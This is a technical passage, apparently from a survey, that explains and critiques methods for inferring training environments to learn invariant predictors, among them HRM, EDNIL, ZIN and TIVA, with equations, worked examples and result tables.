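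An example with one feature shows why the mask matters. The feature x has a mean square of 1, and the model predicts y by θmx, where m is the gate, with squared loss. If bₑ is the average of x · y in environment e, the gradient with respect to θ is −2m(bₑ − θm). The penalty is the variance of this gradient across environments, 4m² · Var(bₑ). It doesn't depend on θ, so the model can reduce it only by closing the gate. If b is 0.8 in one cluster and −0.8 in another of equal weight, the penalty is 2.56 with the gate open, 0.64 with it half open, and 0 with it closed. For an invariant feature, b is the same in both clusters, so the penalty is 0 even with the gate open.

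The fourth step is simple because the features are separate. For the cats-and-dogs photographs, the correct mask is (1, 0, 0), which keeps the animal and returns the background and the signature to the clustering.

### What the theorems prove

Liu and colleagues assume that some features Φ* have the same relation to the label in every possible environment. They also assume these features are sufficient, meaning that Y = f(Φ*) + ε, where the noise ε is independent of the inputs. The relation between the remaining features Ψ* and the label may change arbitrarily. Under these assumptions, they prove that the best predictor based on Φ* has the lowest worst-case error over all environments. They also show that, for any given set of environments, the mask objective reaches its minimum at the most informative features that are invariant across that set.

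Another theorem explains why the clustering should use the remainder and not all the features. It compares two environments using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

D(P¹(Y | X) ‖ P²(Y | X)) ≤ D(P¹(Y | Ψ*) ‖ P²(Y | Ψ*)).

The environments look at least as different when the label is predicted from the spurious features alone as when it is predicted from all the features. Using only the spurious features should therefore make the environments easier to separate. In Colored MNIST, for example, the divergence between the two training environments is 0.044 using colour alone and 0.039 using colour and shape.

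However, the theorem requires an additional assumption about how much information Φ* adds to Ψ* within one environment and across two. In the proof, the difference between the two sides of the inequality is exactly the quantity assumed to be non-negative. The theorem therefore restates the assumption in a more useful form but gives no independent reason to believe it.

Theorem 4.3 covers the whole loop. If the environments rule out every spurious feature, the mask step's optimum is the right set of features. If the features are right and the training data include every environment the model will ever meet, some split of the data both minimises the clustering objective and rules out every spurious feature. Liu and colleagues conclude that if one module is optimal, so is the other, and that the algorithm therefore has a global optimum.

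This shows that the loop could stay at the correct answer if it were already there. But the theorem doesn't show that the loop gets there from its starting guess, or that it can't settle on another answer. The main text claims only that a suitable split exists among those that minimise the objective. The appendix makes a stronger claim, about the environments that the clustering learns, but its proof again shows only that the true split attains the minimum. Expectation-maximisation can also stop at a local optimum. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no convergence guarantee for the clustering, and they think proving one would require a measure of distance between examples. Such a distance is hard to define because HRM groups examples by how their features relate to their labels, and nobody can calculate that relation from a single example.

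The procedure can easily settle on a wrong mask. Suppose images contain two shortcuts, colour and a corner patch, as in the example from Chen and colleagues, and the first mask rejects the patch but keeps the colour. The next clustering sorts the images by whether the patch agrees with the label. Colour is equally reliable in both resulting environments, so it passes the invariance test again and the mask does not change. The feedback can reinforce a wrong mask as well as a correct one, because a feature that the mask wrongly accepts is no longer treated as possibly spurious and cannot shape the next partition.

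The starting guess has another problem. It treats every feature as possibly spurious, so in the first round HRM clusters by the relation between the whole input and the label. If Φ* is sufficient within every source, this relation is the same in all of them, because Ψ* adds no information about the label once Φ* is known. A clustering model flexible enough to learn f would then find no difference between the sources. The first round can separate them only if the model is too simple to represent f or if sufficiency fails. At least one of these conditions held in each of Liu and colleagues' two simulations.

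### Simulations and three real datasets

In the first simulation, the label depended on a weighted sum of the invariant features plus the product of three of them, while every method fitted a linear model. A spurious feature v became correlated with the label through selection. Liu and colleagues kept each generated example with probability

|r|^(−5 · |f(φ) − sign(r) · v|),

so a positive r favours examples where v is close to f(φ), and a negative r favours those where it is close to −f(φ). At r = 1.9, an example one unit away from the favoured value survives only 4% of the time. At r = −1.1 it survives 62% of the time, so the correlation is much weaker and points the other way. The 2,000 training points came 95% from a source with r = 1.9 and 5% from one with r = −1.1. Ten test environments ranged from r = −3 to r = 3.

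| Method | Mean error | Largest error in any test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.510 | 0.608 |
| EIIL | 0.507 | 0.613 |
| IRM with the true environment labels | 0.456 | 0.472 |
| HRM, one pass | 0.488 | 0.577 |
| HRM, full loop | 0.449 | 0.465 |

Comparing the last two rows tests the feedback most directly. A single pass, with no remainder returned to the clustering, reduced the largest error relative to ERM by only about a fifth as much as the full loop did. Liu and colleagues also found that the learned environments differed from one another considerably more after the last clustering than after the first.

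In the second simulation, the label influenced the spurious features, with a strength that varied between environments. With nine invariant features and one spurious feature, a single pass of HRM had an error of 1.430 in the most distant test environment, compared with 0.689 for ERM and 0.392 for IRM with environment labels. After the full loop, HRM's error there was 0.320, almost the same as in training. This is good evidence that the loop can recover from a poor first guess, at least on small problems whose features are already separated.

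The three tests on real data used environments that the researchers had created or chosen:

- For car insurance, the task was to predict who would buy a policy. Liu and colleagues resampled the data so that the customer's sex correlated with the purchase, then reversed the correlation for testing.
- For income, they divided census records into ten environments by sex and race, and trained on 693 people from one environment and 200 from another.
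- For house prices in King County, in the US state of Washington, they trained on houses built between 1900 and 1920 and tested on five later periods.

By Liu and colleagues' count, HRM did best in 16 of the 18 test environments. It even beat IRM, which had the environment labels, and they take this as a sign that manually chosen environments are limited. They may well be right about the house prices, where IRM had to compare houses from the 1900s with houses from the 1910s, which may not differ much. But HRM also had a feature mask and a different penalty, and their version of IRM used neither. HRM's advantage could come from these rather than from better environments. Running the mask step on the given labels would have separated the two explanations.

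### From columns to neural-network features

The fourth step fails on images. No pixel is "the bird" or "the background", so a mask over pixels cannot separate them. The mask could instead be applied to features learned by a neural network, but invariant training gradually removes spurious information from those features. Once the network has learned to ignore the background, the features the mask leaves out no longer contain it either.

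The same five researchers, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, get around this by using features that stay fixed during training. They rely on the theory of the neural tangent kernel, which treats the training of a very wide network as approximately linear in its parameters w:

f_w(x) ≈ f_w₀(x) + ∇_w f_w₀(x) · (w − w₀).

The gradient on the right depends only on the initial parameters w₀, so it works as a fixed list of features for x. Training then amounts to linear regression on these features. Since the list has one entry per parameter, Liu and colleagues compress it to 10 to 25 components, which can be written ψ(x).

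The loop now runs in this smaller space. Given a set of environments, a linear model with the same gradient-variance penalty yields an invariant direction θ_inv. In place of 1 − M, the algorithm subtracts the part of each example that lies along this direction:

ψ(x) − ⟨ψ(x), θ_inv⟩ · θ_inv / ‖θ_inv‖².

The remainder goes back to the clustering. Another loss term trains the actual network so that the change in its outputs stays parallel to θ_inv. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the input is Y(s + βₑv) plus noise, where s and v are perpendicular and βₑ varies between environments. If θ_inv points along s, subtraction leaves only noise and Yβₑv, the term that distinguishes the environments.

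To test whether this solves the problem, they ran a regression twice, once with separate features and once after mixing the features with a random rotation. When the spurious correlation was stronger (r = 1.9), mixing the features raised HRM's mean error from 3.901 to 4.801, while Kernelized HRM's fell from 3.659 to 3.375. ERM's error stayed above 5 in both cases. With separate features and a weaker spurious correlation (r = 1.5), the original HRM did better than the kernel version, so the added complexity can increase error when a simple mask is enough.

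They also used a version of Colored MNIST with 20% label noise, on which a perfect shape-based model would reach 80%. Test accuracy was 10.6% for ERM, 28.2% for HRM, 46.8% for IRM with environment labels and 54.2% for EIIL. Kernelized HRM reached 29.6% after one pass and 64.8% with the full loop. As the loop ran, the learned environments differed more in how colour related to the label, and test accuracy rose too, as expected if each step were helping the other. The final model was about as accurate in training (65.4%) as in testing, so it seems to have stopped relying on colour, but its accuracy was still well below 80%.

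The number of clusters made little difference in a synthetic classification task whose data had two true sources. Test accuracy was between 66.8% and 69.8% with two, three, four or five clusters. Liu and colleagues prove that the remainder is perpendicular to the invariant direction, which follows from how they construct it. But, as before, they say they can verify only empirically that the two steps improve each other.

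Later experiments suggest that convergence is less reliable. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, ran Kernelized HRM ten times on census data with a reversed correlation between sex and income. Average accuracy was 67.9%, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points. The five runs they selected as the best averaged 75.6%, so the other five must have averaged about 60%. On Colored MNIST the standard deviation was 11.5 points, although Liu and colleagues had described the variation in their own results as relatively small. Huang and colleagues also report that accuracy hardly improved between iterations in some runs. This is consistent with the loop sometimes settling on a wrong solution, but also with slow convergence.

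### One network with several heads

Huang and colleagues propose a faster version of the loop called EDNIL. One neural network infers the environments and a second learns the invariant predictor, and training alternates between them. The first network has a shared encoder Ψ, intended to capture spurious features, and a separate output head fₑ for each environment. The probability that an example belongs to environment e depends on how well that environment's head predicts its label:

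P(e | x, y) = exp(−ℓ(fₑ(Ψ(x)), y)/τ) / Σₖ exp(−ℓ(fₖ(Ψ(x)), y)/τ),

where ℓ is the loss and τ controls how sharp the assignment is. With squared error and equally large clusters, this is the same as HRM's formula, with τ in place of 2σ². The heads replace the cluster centres, and ordinary gradient training replaces expectation-maximisation, so the method can use large pretrained networks.

Three terms train the environment network. The diversification term, −Σᵢ wᵢ · maxₑ log P(e | xᵢ, yᵢ), rewards it for assigning each example confidently to one head, and the weights wᵢ give more importance to small environments. This pushes the heads towards different rules for predicting the label. The label-independence term penalises any statistical dependence between environment and label. The last term is the feedback from the invariant predictor Φ, which stays frozen during this step:

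Var_e( E[ℓ(Φ(x), y) | e] ).

It discourages splits where the invariant predictor does much better in one environment than another. The invariant predictor trains with the IRM objective and gives more weight to environments to which the first network confidently assigns examples.

Removing each term shows what it contributes. On the census data, 90% of the men and 10% of the women in training had high incomes, and the test data reversed these proportions. The full method reached 77.5% accuracy. Without the label-independence term it reached 41.3%, about the same as ERM's 40.7%, because the environments followed the label. EIIL can arrive at the same empty solution, so the loop needs an explicit safeguard to avoid it. Without the feedback term, accuracy was 72.5% and varied more between runs. The feedback added five points, while most of the gain over ERM came from diversifying the environments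 and keeping them balanced. The loop contributed a much larger share of the gain in HRM's simulations.

The feedback term also depends on the predictor having already learned the right feature. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped some of the labels in Colored MNIST, and splitting the data by whether the label was flipped makes colour look stable and shape spurious. The term strongly discourages this harmful split if the predictor uses shape. If the predictor uses colour, the term allows the harmful split and discourages the useful one, which separates examples by whether colour agrees with the label. EDNIL starts with an encoder and one head trained by ERM. This will tend to put colour on the spurious side first, but the objective does not guarantee it.

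| Test (accuracy in the worst case) | ERM | EIIL | Kernelized HRM | EDNIL | IRM with ideal environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, correlation reversed | 40.7% | 70.2% | 67.9% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Colored MNIST, colour right 10% of the time | 21.7% | 63.1% | 58.0% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 72.8% | 68.6% | not run | 78.6% | 83.2% |
| SNLI, misleading sentence pairs | 52.6% | 51.7% | not run | 54.5% | 56.9% |

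For the last column, Huang and colleagues divided the data using the known shortcut, for instance by whether colour agreed with the label. EDNIL matched this oracle on Colored MNIST and came close on the census data. The comparison with Kernelized HRM is uneven because that method required too much computation to run on all 50,000 images and used only 5,000. It was also too slow for Waterbirds and SNLI.

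The advantage is smaller on the last two datasets. On Waterbirds, EDNIL gained about six points over ERM, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The task in SNLI is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither, and the wording of the second sentence often reveals the answer. On pairs where that wording is misleading, EDNIL improved on ERM by only 1.9 points. The oracle improved on ERM by only 4.3 points, so better environments alone would probably not have helped much more.

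On Waterbirds, EDNIL was less sensitive than EIIL to how long the initial ERM model had trained. But it assumes a data-generating process in which the invariant features determine the label, and the label and the environment together determine the spurious features. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not follow this process and that the method needs a stronger guarantee.

### Methods since 2025

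Some recent work still sorts by the spurious remainder but simplifies the clustering. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) separates each graph's features into stable and environmental ones and clusters the environmental features with K-means. It then encourages the label to be independent of the cluster given the stable features. *Large Language Model Enhanced Graph Invariant Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2025) does something similar for a graph of users and the items they interacted with.

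K-means on the features ignores the label, whereas HRM clusters by the relation between feature and label. If K-means sorted bird photographs perfectly by background, all the water pictures would be in one environment and all the land pictures in the other. A representation that still contained the background would then determine the environment, so the label would be independent of the environment given that representation, and the background would pass the test for stable features. Methods that use K-means this way therefore depend heavily on the first separation into stable and environmental features, because the clusters may not be able to correct a mistake in it.

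The alternating procedure has also been applied to problems without an obvious shortcut. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) introduces DynaInfer, which learns from trajectories of dynamical systems when neither the environment of each trajectory nor the number of environments is known. In each training round, it holds the neural networks fixed and uses their prediction errors to infer which environment each trajectory belongs to. Like HRM's clustering, it looks for an assignment that makes prediction error small.

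*ProME* (2026), by contrast, is closer to EIIL. After a warm-up with a form of ERM, it measures how strongly the learned representation supports each example's label and splits the training set at the median. It then applies the IRMv1 penalty and the REx penalty on differences in loss. A median split produces two environments of equal size, which limits how much they can differ when exceptions are rare. On data like Waterbirds, where 5% of the birds are on the unusual background, the exceptions would make up 10% of the low-support half even if all of them fell there. The background would then predict the label correctly 100% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.

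## Adding information from outside the inputs and labels

EIIL, HRM and EDNIL all work from pooled inputs and labels, and each depends on an assumption about the shortcut. EIIL, for example, needs ERM to rely more on the shortcut than on the intended feature. Nobody can check this without already knowing the shortcut. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) argue that a better algorithm could not remove the problem. They describe two ways of generating data that produce the same pooled dataset but have opposite spurious features. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data cannot determine which way the data was generated, so it needs information from outside the dataset.

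### Two processes, one dataset

The example has two features, X₁ and X₂, and a label Y, each equal to 0 or 1. X₁ can represent the shape of a digit and X₂ its colour. The data come in equal parts from two environments.

In the stable-shape process, X₁ is a fair coin toss, and Y equals X₁ with probability 75%. X₂ then equals Y with probability 80% in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2. These are the proportions used in Colored MNIST. In the stable-colour process, X₂ is the coin toss, and Y equals X₂ with probability 85%. X₁ then equals Y with probability 80% in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2.

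Within an environment, whether X₁ agrees with the label is independent of whether X₂ does, so the joint probabilities are simple products:

| Process and environment | Both agree with Y | Only X₁ agrees | Only X₂ agrees | Neither agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable shape, environment 1 | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 | 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 |
| Stable shape, environment 2 | 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 | 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 | 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 |
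| **Stable shape, pooled** | **0.6375** | **0.1125** | **0.2125** | **0.0375** |
| Stable colour, environment 1 | 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 | 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 | 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 | 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 |
| Stable colour, environment 2 | 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595 | 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 | 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.255 | 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 |
| **Stable colour, pooled** | **0.6375** | **0.1125** | **0.2125** | **0.0375** |

Each probability divides equally between Y = 0 and Y = 1, so the two pooled distributions are identical. More data would only make the estimates of the same four numbers more precise. An algorithm will therefore learn the same thing from both distributions, and a model that uses shape, colour or both will rely on a spurious feature in at least one of the two cases. Lin and colleagues also made images according to the stable-colour process, and EIIL kept the wrong feature on them.

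Environment labels are enough to identify the invariant feature, because only that feature agrees with the label equally often in both environments. It is shape in the first process and colour in the second. The example extends Eisenstein's point about a single body of reviews to data that come from several sources when the record of each data point's source has been discarded.

### What the theorem rules out

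Lin and colleagues count a feature as invariant if it directly causes the label. Their Theorem 1 states that for any pooled distribution P(X, Y), another process generates the same distribution but makes at least one of the original spurious features invariant. The theorem requires only that P(X_s, Y) is not zero, where X_s stands for the spurious features.

The proof swaps the roles of the features. By the rules of probability,

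P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s) · P(Y | X_s) · P(X_v | Y, X_s).

The right-hand side can be read as a procedure for generating the data. The spurious feature is drawn first, then a label with the frequencies that go with that feature in the data, and finally an invariant feature that fits both. In Waterbirds, this means drawing a landscape, then a label based on the landscape, and then a suitable bird. We know from biology, not from the statistics of the photographs, that a bird's species doesn't depend on the landscape in this way. If there are several invariant features, the proof moves only one of them after the label and leaves the others as causes of the label.

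The theorem therefore rules out an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the invariant features from every pooled dataset, even with a larger network or unlimited data. A method can still succeed on a given dataset if a correct assumption rules out one of the two readings. For example, if we assume that the shortcut is the feature that best predicts the label, we can conclude from the four numbers in the table that colour, at 85%, is the shortcut. This assumption is true of Colored MNIST but false of the stable-colour process. Lin and colleagues attribute the success of EIIL and HRM to such assumptions and ask researchers to state them openly.

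Everyone in this debate has to assume something, and they disagree about which assumptions they can defend. I think this is the strongest argument for outside information, although Lin and colleagues put more weight on the theorem. An assumption about which feature a network learns first concerns a shortcut that nobody has identified. With a recorded variable, such as the date of a photograph, a person can ask whether it could affect the label other than through the features we want the model to use. Such variables are also easy to obtain, since forecasting data come with a time index, satellite images with coordinates, and many photographs with metadata.

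### A partition that depends only on outside information

ZIN, the method Lin and colleagues propose, determines each example's environment from an auxiliary variable Z alone. A small network ρ maps Z to a probability for each of K environments, with K set by the user (two by default). Two examples with the same Z therefore always receive the same assignment, even if their labels differ. EIIL has no such restriction because it stores a separate number for every example.

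The training objective is

R(ω, Φ) + λ Σₖ [ Rₖ(ω, Φ) − Rₖ(ωₖ, Φ) ].

Φ selects the features, ω is a classifier that all environments share, and ωₖ is a classifier fitted to environment k alone. R is the average loss, and Rₖ is the same average with each example weighted by its probability of being in environment k. The bracket measures how much the loss in an environment falls when it has its own classifier. If the selected features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, the loss doesn't fall. Training chooses the partition ρ to make the sum of the brackets as large as possible, and Φ and ω to make the whole objective small.

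With the usual log loss and the best possible classifiers, the objective for a set of features Φ becomes

H(Y | Φ) + λ · [ H(Y | Φ) − H(Y | Φ, ρ(Z)) ],

where the conditional entropy H(Y | Φ) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the features are known. For the stable-shape process, with the source of each image as Z, the values in bits are:

| Features kept | H(Y given features) | Penalty | Objective at λ = 10 | Objective at λ = 30 |
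|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shape | 0.811 | 0 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| Colour | 0.610 | 0.014 | 0.754 | 1.041 |
| Shape and colour | 0.511 | 0.012 | 0.635 | 0.881 |

At λ = 10, the model still does best by keeping both features. When λ is above about 24, it does best by using shape alone. λ has to be large because 80% and 90% are not very different, which makes the penalties small.

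In practice, Lin and colleagues replace the brackets with squared gradients like those of IRMv1 and train in two stages. They first train the model by ERM while fitting ρ to find the partition on which this model most violates invariance, then freeze ρ and train the model for invariance. They fault EIIL for not optimising its two stages jointly, but their own implementation only approximates a joint search. The methods still differ in that ρ receives only Z.

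### Two conditions on the auxiliary variable

Lin and colleagues prove that the objective selects exactly the invariant features, for a suitable λ, if Z meets two conditions. Condition 1 protects the invariant features. Once they are known, no partition based on Z may reveal anything more about the label:

H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every ρ.

Condition 2 concerns exposure. For each spurious feature X_s, at least one partition must make a difference:

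H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) ≥ C for some ρ and some C > 0.

In the example, knowing the source leaves the uncertainty given shape at 0.811 bits, and lowers the uncertainty given colour from 0.610 to 0.595.

ZIN requires both conditions. If Condition 1 fails, some partition makes an invariant feature look unstable. Since ρ is trained to maximize the penalty, it can produce that partition, and a large λ then pushes the model to drop the feature. If Condition 2 fails for a spurious feature, using it alongside the invariant ones adds no penalty and reduces the error, so the model keeps it. However, these are conditions for ZIN's objective to work, and a method with different assumptions might succeed without them.

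The proof also assumes that adding a feature never reduces an existing penalty to zero. This fails if the invariant features determine the label completely, because then no uncertainty is left to differ between environments, but Lin and colleagues expect some noise in most real data. Their guarantee covers selection among separate features. They extend it to linear mixtures of features if there are as many suitably varied environments as IRM's own guarantee requires, but not to the nonlinear features of a deep network.

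A partition that can depend on each example's label breaks Condition 1. It can separate the examples by label, an empty solution that EIIL can also produce. Each environment then contains only one label, so its classifier always predicts that label, and H(Y | Φ, ρ) is 0 for any features. The objective becomes (1 + λ) · H(Y | Φ), which ranks sets of features just as ERM does, so inferring environments would lead back to the ERM model.

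Lin and colleagues say this violation occurs with partitions based on the label, on the inputs and label together, or on the example's index, and they count EIIL as an instance. This is fair as a statement about guarantees, but EIIL searches only once, against a single biased model, and it finds a useful partition on Colored MNIST.

They tested the conditions on simulated data in which two coordinates place each example in a square. The shortcut was 99.9% reliable in one half of the square and 80% reliable in the other, so its reliability varied along only one coordinate.

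| What ZIN received as Z | Condition violated | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | None | 77.3% |
| The relevant coordinate | None | 77.2% |
| The irrelevant coordinate | 2 | 16.8% |
| The inputs | 1 | 26.0% |
| The inputs and the label | 1 | 58.9% |

ERM reached 16.6% here, so an uninformative Z barely changed ZIN's result. EIIL's 58.7% is almost the same as ZIN's result with inputs and label, which fits the claim that EIIL is a case of this kind. IRM with the four true regions reached only 70.0%. Those regions included two pairs of duplicates, which ZIN merged, and Lin and colleagues suggest that this made ZIN's environments more effective.

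### Which variables qualify

Condition 1 is easier to judge with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For Colored MNIST the graph is

shape → label → colour ← source.

Source and label both influence colour. Two causes of the same effect do not become informative about each other unless one also looks at the effect. Given shape alone, the source therefore says nothing about the label, as Condition 1 requires. Given colour, it does matter, because colour is a more reliable guide in one source than in the other. Other variables that somebody might have recorded with the images fare differently:

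| Variable | Arrow | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the image | source → colour | Holds | Holds |
| Writer, if writers favour different digits | writer → shape | Holds | Holds |
| Whether someone flipped the label | flip → label | Fails | Fails |
| Folder in which someone filed the image by label | label → folder | Fails | Holds |
| An unrelated coin toss | None | Holds | Fails |

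Lin and colleagues require that the invariant features block every path between the auxiliary information Z and the label, and that Z be neither a direct cause nor a direct effect of the label. Within that limit, they recommend using as much auxiliary information as possible, because nobody can verify Condition 2 for an undiscovered shortcut.

Condition 1 also cannot be verified from the data, because checking it directly would require the invariant features. Someone who understands how the data arose has to supply that knowledge. They must know where Z belongs in the graph, but they don't have to name the shortcut, which reduces how much they need to know.

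### Faces and land cover in 2022

Lin and colleagues trained models on CelebA to recognise whether a person is smiling, using training images in which most of the women smile and most of the men do not. ZIN received up to seven annotations (young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under the eyes and chubby) but not the person's sex. All methods used the fixed features of a pretrained ResNet-18, a small image network by today's standards.

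| Method | Extra information | Mean test accuracy | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| EIIL | None | 71.5% | 50.5% |
| ZIN | One attribute | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| ZIN | Four attributes | 75.2% | 63.5% |
| ZIN | Seven attributes | 76.3% | 67.3% |
| IRM | Environments based on sex | 78.4% | 75.0% |

With seven attributes, ZIN closed more than two thirds of the gap between ERM and IRM. Some of these attributes, such as blond hair, are probably more common in one sex than the other, so a combination of them can partly stand in for sex. Sagawa and colleagues' experiment with lipstick annotations worked in a similar way. ZIN draws the boundary between environments using attributes that people had annotated and Lin and colleagues had chosen.

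One of the seven attributes Lin and colleagues chose, high cheekbones, seems to violate their own Condition 1. Smiling lifts the cheeks, so an annotator may well record high cheekbones because the person is smiling, which would make the annotation an effect of the label. The result improved anyway, so a mild violation may do little harm in practice, but they did not test the attributes separately.

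The land-cover task was to classify the vegetation or other cover of a place from a series of satellite measurements. The training data came from outside Africa and the test data from Africa. On the African data, ERM reached 58.3% accuracy and EIIL 64.8%. ZIN reached 62.5% when it used climate variables to form environments and 66.1% when it used latitude and longitude. Giving ERM the climate variables as ordinary inputs lowered its accuracy in Africa to 54.8%, while slightly raising it on data like the training set.

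Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker result for climate to a violation of Condition 1, because climate carries information about the land cover itself. This is plausible, since rainfall affects whether a place is forest or desert, but location largely determines climate, so it should violate the condition too. Using location outperformed EIIL, which used no auxiliary information, by only 1.3 points, and Lin and colleagues give no measure of variation for this test. The test therefore supports the method much less strongly than the CelebA results do.

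### Finding the auxiliary variable among the inputs

ZIN requires causal knowledge. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), three of whom also co-wrote ZIN, responded with *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, which proposes finding a suitable Z automatically by looking for inputs that are independent of the label. Ordinary training ignores these inputs because they are useless for prediction, but they may still show where an example came from.

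The argument for their method, TIVA, assumes that the data follow a causal graph and are faithful to it, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. Any effect of the label, direct or indirect, then depends on the label, so an input that is independent of the label cannot be one of its effects. Once the direct causes of a variable are known, only its effects carry further information about it. So the input adds no information about the label beyond X_v, and Condition 1 holds. Unlike Condition 1, independence from the label can be estimated from the data.

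This does not contradict Theorem 1, because Tan and colleagues assume that the inputs include variables that are independent of the label and expose every spurious feature. They acknowledge that TIVA reduces to ERM without such variables. The two processes in the table have none, since their only inputs, X₁ and X₂, both depend on the label.

The argument also has a gap when TIVA builds new features instead of selecting existing ones. Let D record whether shape and colour point to different labels. In the pooled data they do so in 32.5% of the images with each label, so D is independent of the label. But D is informative about the label once we know the shape, because shape predicts the label correctly 94% of the time when colour agrees with it and 35% of the time when it doesn't. Splitting the data by D gives a penalty of 0.300 bits for shape, 0.098 bits for colour, and 0 for the two together.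 The objective would then keep both features, as ERM does. Faithfulness fails for D, although it can hold for the original variables.

TIVA has two versions. The first learns a gate for each input variable, which stays open if the variable helps predict the label, and then inverts the gates to select the remaining variables. This version selects only existing variables, as the proof requires. The second trains an encoder whose output should help reconstruct the input but should not let another network predict the label. The proof does not cover this version because the encoder can construct new features, such as D.

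The difference matters for images, where a single pixel means little. On the CelebA task, without any annotations, TIVA found useful information only with the encoder version, which lacks the guarantee. That version reached 60.3% worst accuracy, while the selection version reached 45.7%, slightly below ERM. The rate at which smiling and sex matched differed by 28 points between the environments TIVA inferred, which explains why an invariance penalty could expose the shortcut.

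On the land-cover task, both versions reached 68.3%, compared with 66.1% for ZIN with location. However, Tan and colleagues had included latitude and longitude in TIVA's inputs, just as they included the time index in a simulation where the shortcut changed over time. TIVA found these variables without being told which they were, but somebody still had to record and include them. Location is also probably not independent of land cover, because deserts and forests depend so much on latitude. If a variable is informative about the label only through X_v, as with the writers who favour certain digits, ZIN can use it, but it would fail a strict test of independence.

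### Asking pretrained models for candidates

Theorem 1 treats features as unnamed variables. If we learn that X₁ is the shape of a digit, X₂ is the colour of the ink, and the task is to read the digit, we can easily choose between the two processes. A language model trained on a large part of the internet can often make the same choice. Its knowledge is also outside information, drawn from what people have written about digits, birds and hospitals.

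*LADDER* (2024) uses outside information to correct an image classifier. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, proposes hypotheses about attributes behind the classifier's errors. LADDER scores each image for the relevant attributes and gives it a pseudo-label of 1 if the resulting probability is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. It uses the pseudo-labels to build a balanced dataset for each attribute from held-out validation data. The pseudo-labels replace human group annotations, but their quality depends on the hypotheses and the scoring.

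LADDER looks for groups where the classifier makes unusually many errors, so it relies on part of EIIL's assumption that mistakes point to the shortcut. *ConceptScope* (2025) describes several earlier tools with the same starting point. One of them, DOMINO, clusters images using the model's predictions, the true labels and image embeddings, then finds the keywords closest to each cluster. ConceptScope looks for biases in the dataset itself without training an additional model, so it doesn't depend on one model's errors. However, how often a concept appears with a class is not enough to show whether the concept is spurious, since beaks, which are not spurious, appear with birds even more reliably than water does.

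Candidates are easy to generate in bulk. *Bias Beyond Demographics* (2025) used GPT-4o to turn captions from a general collection of photographs into a list of 12,848 attributes that might bias a model. GPT-4o also rated each attribute's social impact from 1 to 5, and keeping only those rated above 3 left 3,857. That filter suits the paper's purpose of probing vision-language models for bias, but social impact is not a measure of instability. Background water, the shortcut in Waterbirds, would presumably have scored poorly.

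Candidates therefore need a separate test. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses one model to caption every image and another to extract the objects, descriptions and settings from the captions, merging words with the same meaning. It then checks which of these a vision-language model wrongly associates with the target. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) explicitly separates proposing candidates from testing them, and doesn't rely on a language model to name anything. It uses several "views" of the data to generate ways of dividing each class, then uses the model under repair to test each division on examples where the suspected cue is reversed. Evidence of a shortcut can thus come from outside the model, while the test shows whether this model uses it. The paper reports better worst-group accuracy on vision, language, speech and medical benchmarks.

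The spurious attribute does not have to be named either. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) uses an image model to split each picture into concept tokens, derives pseudo-labels for the spurious attribute from them, and trains with GroupDRO. These concepts need not correspond to words, so the method could help with shortcuts a caption would leave out, such as the noise of a particular scanner. But people will find it harder to judge whether an unnamed concept is irrelevant.

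Much of this work still involves people. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), GPT-4o examined mistakes made by vision-language models and suggested which feature had misled them, such as an umbrella that made a sunny scene look rainy. Human annotators then confirmed or corrected every suggestion. For *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025), the researchers judged by hand whether each attribute belonged to the object, using heatmaps, Wikipedia and ChatGPT to help. They also tried giving language models instructions such as "Only focus on" the object itself, because models asked to describe a class tend to include its usual surroundings. *PRISM* (2025) states that identifying spurious attributes requires prior knowledge of the task or an external dataset.

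GPT-4o is well behind current models, so these papers are a poor guide to how many shortcuts a language model could identify today. A better model's answers would still be based on what usually occurs together in its training data, which can mislead, as the umbrella example shows. A model may also correctly identify that grass is not part of a cow, which is a judgment of relevance in Bell and Wang's terms, but be unable to predict whether the correlation between them will change at the next farm. That prediction requires data from the other farm or knowledge about it.

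## Causal discovery with known and hidden environments

Causal structure is one form of such knowledge. Rain helps crops grow, and a larger harvest puts more grain in the barn. If the weather changes, or farmers start selling their grain earlier, a given amount of rain should still produce about the same harvest, but the relation between the harvest and the grain in the barn may well change. We can therefore tell that rain is a safer predictor of harvests in another region than stored grain is, without having seen data from there.

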